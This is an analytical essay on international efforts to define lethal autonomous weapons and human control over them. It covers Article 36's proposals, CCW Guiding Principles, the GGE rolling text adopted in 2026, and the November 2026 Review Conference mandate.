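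Moyes's largest omission is that he did not say how many square kilometres, hours or strikes would be too many. He thought figures for the number and scale of strikes were "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" and preferred general principles at that stage. States have accepted numerical limits before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. But a single limit on area would be hard to justify for both the open sea and a city, so Moyes had some reason to avoid one.

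Without figures, the rules depend heavily on how "sufficient" is interpreted. Moyes conceded in 2016 that existing law did not settle what was sufficient for each element of control, including how much a commander must know about the area. In 2024 Article 36 proposed agreeing short general rules first and evaluating particular technologies later, partly through national weapon reviews. Agreed rules would make those reviews work better, but each government would still be judging its own weapons, and Moyes had originally doubted that the reviews were an adequate safeguard.

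Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, tried to specify how much control is enough. They adapted a scale of five levels from Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
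5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

They would require level one or two for every weapon unless states had agreed an exception. Each exception would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, a purely defensive gun that fires only at objects might operate at level four in sufficiently structured surroundings. They would rule out level five unless the limits on area and time were strict enough that targeting decisions could still be traced to a person.

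This is much stricter than Moyes's plan. His category begins at roughly level four, because at the lower-numbered levels a person assesses the target before the weapon fires. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore forbid everything in it until states agreed otherwise, while Moyes would allow whatever states had not prohibited, subject to duties. Article 36's leaflet would regulate the use of the Brimstone to search an area for tanks, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt this use from their ban. They noted that an earlier version that worked only in this way had been incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification to let a person select the target with a laser.

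Their scheme gives governments a clear default, which Moyes's lacks, but states would have to negotiate every exception. "Severely circumscribed" limits are also no easier to measure than "sufficient" control.

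## How states responded, and whether definitions held up the talks

In November 2019, the month Moyes outlined his treaty, the CCW's parties adopted eleven Guiding Principles on LAWS, ten of which they had finalised a year earlier. The new one, principle (c), concerned the human part in using force, which the parties called "human-machine interaction". Under the principle, this interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that people use the weapon lawfully. The amount of interaction needed would depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

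Moyes reviewed each principle in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). He called principle (c) "a useful addition, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He liked its link between human involvement and legal compliance, but found almost no guidance on what the people involved had to do. Even "operational context" was unclear, since it could mean the circumstances of one use or merely that "the system will be used at sea". On the second reading, an engineer could take account of the context years before anyone planned an attack.

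He also thought the principles on accountability missed the real difficulty. States had agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine, which few people disputed. Moyes worried about a commander who is formally accountable for a weapon but not reasonably responsible for what it does, because the armed forces have authorised it to operate with too much freedom. He argued that as armed forces got used to such weapons, they might spread responsibility so thinly that it no longer fell on anyone.

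### Britain's account of control

Britain opposed new law throughout this period, but Moyes approved of much of what it told the GGE. In *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, Moyes (2020) summarised Britain as saying that people could control a weapon by constraining its target profiles, where and for how long it operates, and how many times it applies force. Britain also said that design and training should together make the weapon understandable to its operators, and that different contexts might call for different constraints. This is close to Moyes's own list of duties. He suggested that Britain collect these scattered points under principle (c), so that other governments could build on them.

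Britain also claimed that existing law was sufficient, and that disagreement among states showed that new law was impossible anyway. Moyes replied that the disagreement counted against existing law too, since Britain might believe that the law already requires a commander to set the area and duration of a weapon's use, but other states might not. He was right that a rule is not clear if governments read it differently, but his reply does less to show that they could agree on a clearer one.

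By 2023 Britain preferred a characterisation of autonomous weapons to a definition. Its objection to new law had never depended on either, because it considered existing law sufficient however the weapons were described.

### The rolling text

The CCW's parties gave the GGE a three-year mandate in November 2023 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, a 2024 article, called the mandate "weak and without ambition". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put possible elements into a rolling text divided into boxes. The first box held the characterisation of autonomous weapons and others held possible rules, so states could work on both at once. Article 36 welcomed the characterisation in the July 2024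 version.

The definition remained contentious. In a briefing in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair said that delegations disagreed over existing defensive systems, the role of a human operator, and the distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a revised first box that he issued on a Wednesday in September 2025, more suggestions for it the next day, and further thoughts on the critical functions that Friday.

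The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The weapons and components no longer had to be functionally integrated, only "operating together". They had to be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention "by a human being operating the system", and the engagement had to happen "in a way that results in loss of life".

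Each of these changes affects what the characterisation covers. Chairs had used "integrated" since at least November 2024, and "functionally" came later. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, explained the purpose of "functionally integrated" in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the weapon. The chair told delegates that "operating together" meant much the same. Sari doubted this. In a network of sensors and launchers, a different sensor may find the target each time, and anything capable of contributing might count as part of the weapon. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

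Israel's delegate, by contrast, said in a UN transcript of the talks that wording about components that "operate together" addressed several of Israel's concerns about the "potentially broad scope of functionally integrated". A government and a legal scholar thus disagreed about which phrase was wider, which suggests that the consensus on this point was partly an agreement on wording rather than meaning.

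The word "identify" had also been added to the definition and later removed. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, listed its return among the changes of December 2025. To meet the definition, a weapon must now identify, select and engage a target, not just select and engage one. If a person identifies a column of tanks and a missile then chooses which tank to hit, the missile clearly selects and engages a target, but a government could argue that it has not identified one.

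Delegates had long put off deciding whether "lethal" mattered. In December the chair removed a passage explaining the word. A later draft added "with lethal force", which Israel welcomed, and the final text refers to loss of life. Read literally, that wording excludes weapons that can only injure people or destroy unmanned equipment. The Phalanx is still a difficult case because it usually targets missiles but could presumably shoot down a crewed aircraft.

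The text also excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out decides the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents. This excludes many "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves after a person has chosen the target. On 31 August, according to another UN transcript, one delegation said it wanted the characterisation to be "broader rather than too narrow" and noted concern that an exclusion of this kind might go too far. Software that only recommends targets to people also falls outside the characterisation. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted this about an earlier version of the rolling text, citing the systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza as an example.

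The result resembles the category Moyes proposed in 2019. Both depend on what a machine does rather than how intelligent it is, and both exclude cases where a person has already made the specific decision. His category was wider because it was not limited to lethal force. The resemblance is not evidence that he influenced the text, because the American and Red Cross definitions had relied on similar functions for years before he described his category.

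Governments did not agree on whether they had adopted a definition. An AFP report, published by Geo News as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), said nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons. In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) had called the draft's characterisation of them a "workable and principled definition" and the foundation for everything that followed. But Turkey told the final session that the characterisation was only "descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings", according to a UN transcript.

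### Judgement and control

The rolling text used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes how delegates were still debating the meaning of the rolling text's phrase in September 2025. The chair had written a background paper on that phrase for the year's talks.

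The United States prefers the terms "judgement" and "appropriate". Its 2012 directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the American view, the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and people can exercise judgement when they test a weapon or decide to launch it, even if they cannot steer it afterwards. "Control" suggests a continuing ability to affect what happens, which some existing weapons do not allow. The compromise phrase contains both nouns, so supporters of a treaty kept "control" and the United States could cite "judgement".

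Moyes preferred "meaningful", but by his own argument the adjective matters less than the details attached to it. The September 2026 text included some details as measures for complying with IHL, namely limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical area and scale of an operation, and ways to deactivate a weapon where feasible.

Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement in these provisions "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be taken to require constant direct control. The second point is compatible with what Moyes wanted, since he never asked for a person to steer every weapon, but the first conflicts with his view that existing law left the necessary limits unspecified.

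### The argument for defining first

Some scholars who have compared the official definitions argue that the differences between them impede agreement, which is a serious objection to Moyes's approach. If one government thinks an autonomous weapon must understand its commander's intentions and another thinks it need only select and engage a target, they can both sign a rule requiring human control of autonomous weapons without agreeing on a single weapon it covers. The agreement would then fail when somebody tried to apply it. A government also needs to know what a rule covers before it can work out what it would have to give up. On this view, delegates who postpone the definition are only hiding their disagreement and will have to face it later under worse conditions.

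The history of the rolling text gives this argument some support. Israel and Sari read the same phrase differently, and Sari expected the unresolved questions to come up again in any future negotiations.

Noam Lubell, a professor of international law, gave evidence in 2023 to the same House of Lords committee as Moyes and supported rules that apply however the systems are defined. For example, a commander must limit harm to civilians whether the weapon is autonomous, automated or as simple as a catapult. A duty to understand what will trigger a weapon could likewise apply to any weapon with a trigger.

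Prohibitions are harder to write without first defining autonomy, because a government that promises never to use a weapon needs to know what it has given up. But a general definition of autonomy would not tell it that. A ban on weapons that use sensors to target people depends mostly on what "target people" means, which negotiators could define separately. The argument for defining autonomy first is therefore strongest when deciding which weapons a treaty covers at all, and Moyes had accepted since 2019 that states needed to draw that boundary carefully.

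### The November 2026 Review Conference

Support for a treaty grew while the GGE worked on its text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW. The text that the GGE adopted in September disappointed some of them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said it did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

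On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where states decide by majority, called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for what the GGE should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to negotiate a new protocol within a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which governments could revise easily and put into practice without ratification. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞.

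| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

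The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Its parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus but did not commit to making it binding, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The instrument is to specify which IHL principles and requirements apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The GGE will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, under which the group could only draft elements, but it does not authorize the group to negotiate a treaty.

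About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu as *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Reuters also said Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. The conference's final document does not name the objectors.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gave a more detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He wrote that supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another during the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia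 reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Løvold was not a neutral observer, and part of his account rests on what delegates said in the corridors, but Reuters independently reported hours of argument that night over a few words.

### What stalled the talks

The words that Løvold said Russia rejected that night were not part of a definition of autonomous weapons. Every member of the GGE had accepted a characterisation eleven weeks earlier, and the conference formally endorsed the text that contained it. The parties disagreed about whether to negotiate at all and whether the result should restrict anyone. The United States had refused to negotiate any new document in April 2018, when there was no agreed characterisation, so having one did not remove its objection to binding rules.

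This counts against the view that an agreed definition would have made a treaty possible. Definitions did take up a great deal of time, especially before 2019, and they gave reluctant governments something to discuss instead of rules. An early agreement on scope might have let supporters of a treaty build momentum before the major powers had invested so heavily in these weapons, but there is no way to test that. Turkey's statement also suggests that states may have accepted the characterisation in 2026 only because it committed them to nothing, and that they would have fought much harder over the same words in a treaty.

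The record also gives little support to the hope that talking about human control would bring governments together. By September 2026 they had discussed control at length and written down several of the limits Moyes recommended, but they had not agreed on what to prohibit. The ICRC pointed out before the conference that the GGE had mostly reaffirmed general principles of IHL. The text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people or weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, although the second ban had wide support. Both bans are close to prohibitions that Moyes proposed in 2019.

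Moyes had blamed the CCW's way of working as well as definitions. In his commentary on the Guiding Principles, he complained that states in the CCW repeated things nobody disputed, such as that IHL applies to these weapons, because raising contested questions would take longer and risk disputes. He called this the "erosive capacity of the CCW and similar multilateral frameworks". The last principle called the CCW an appropriate framework for the subject. Moyes observed that this did not make it the appropriate forum, and that whether its "mode of operation" could produce a meaningful outcome was "a very different question".

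Consensus is the most important feature of that mode of operation, and the events of November 2026 support his doubt. In Geneva, a majority large enough to pass a resolution in New York failed to get the word "negotiate" into a mandate. But the consensus rule blocks a proposal only when a government chooses to object. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere and adopt a text by vote, as Løvold and some other observers now recommend, and the United States, Russia and Israel could then decline to join it. The GGE is due to begin work under its new mandate on 1 March 2027, again by consensus.
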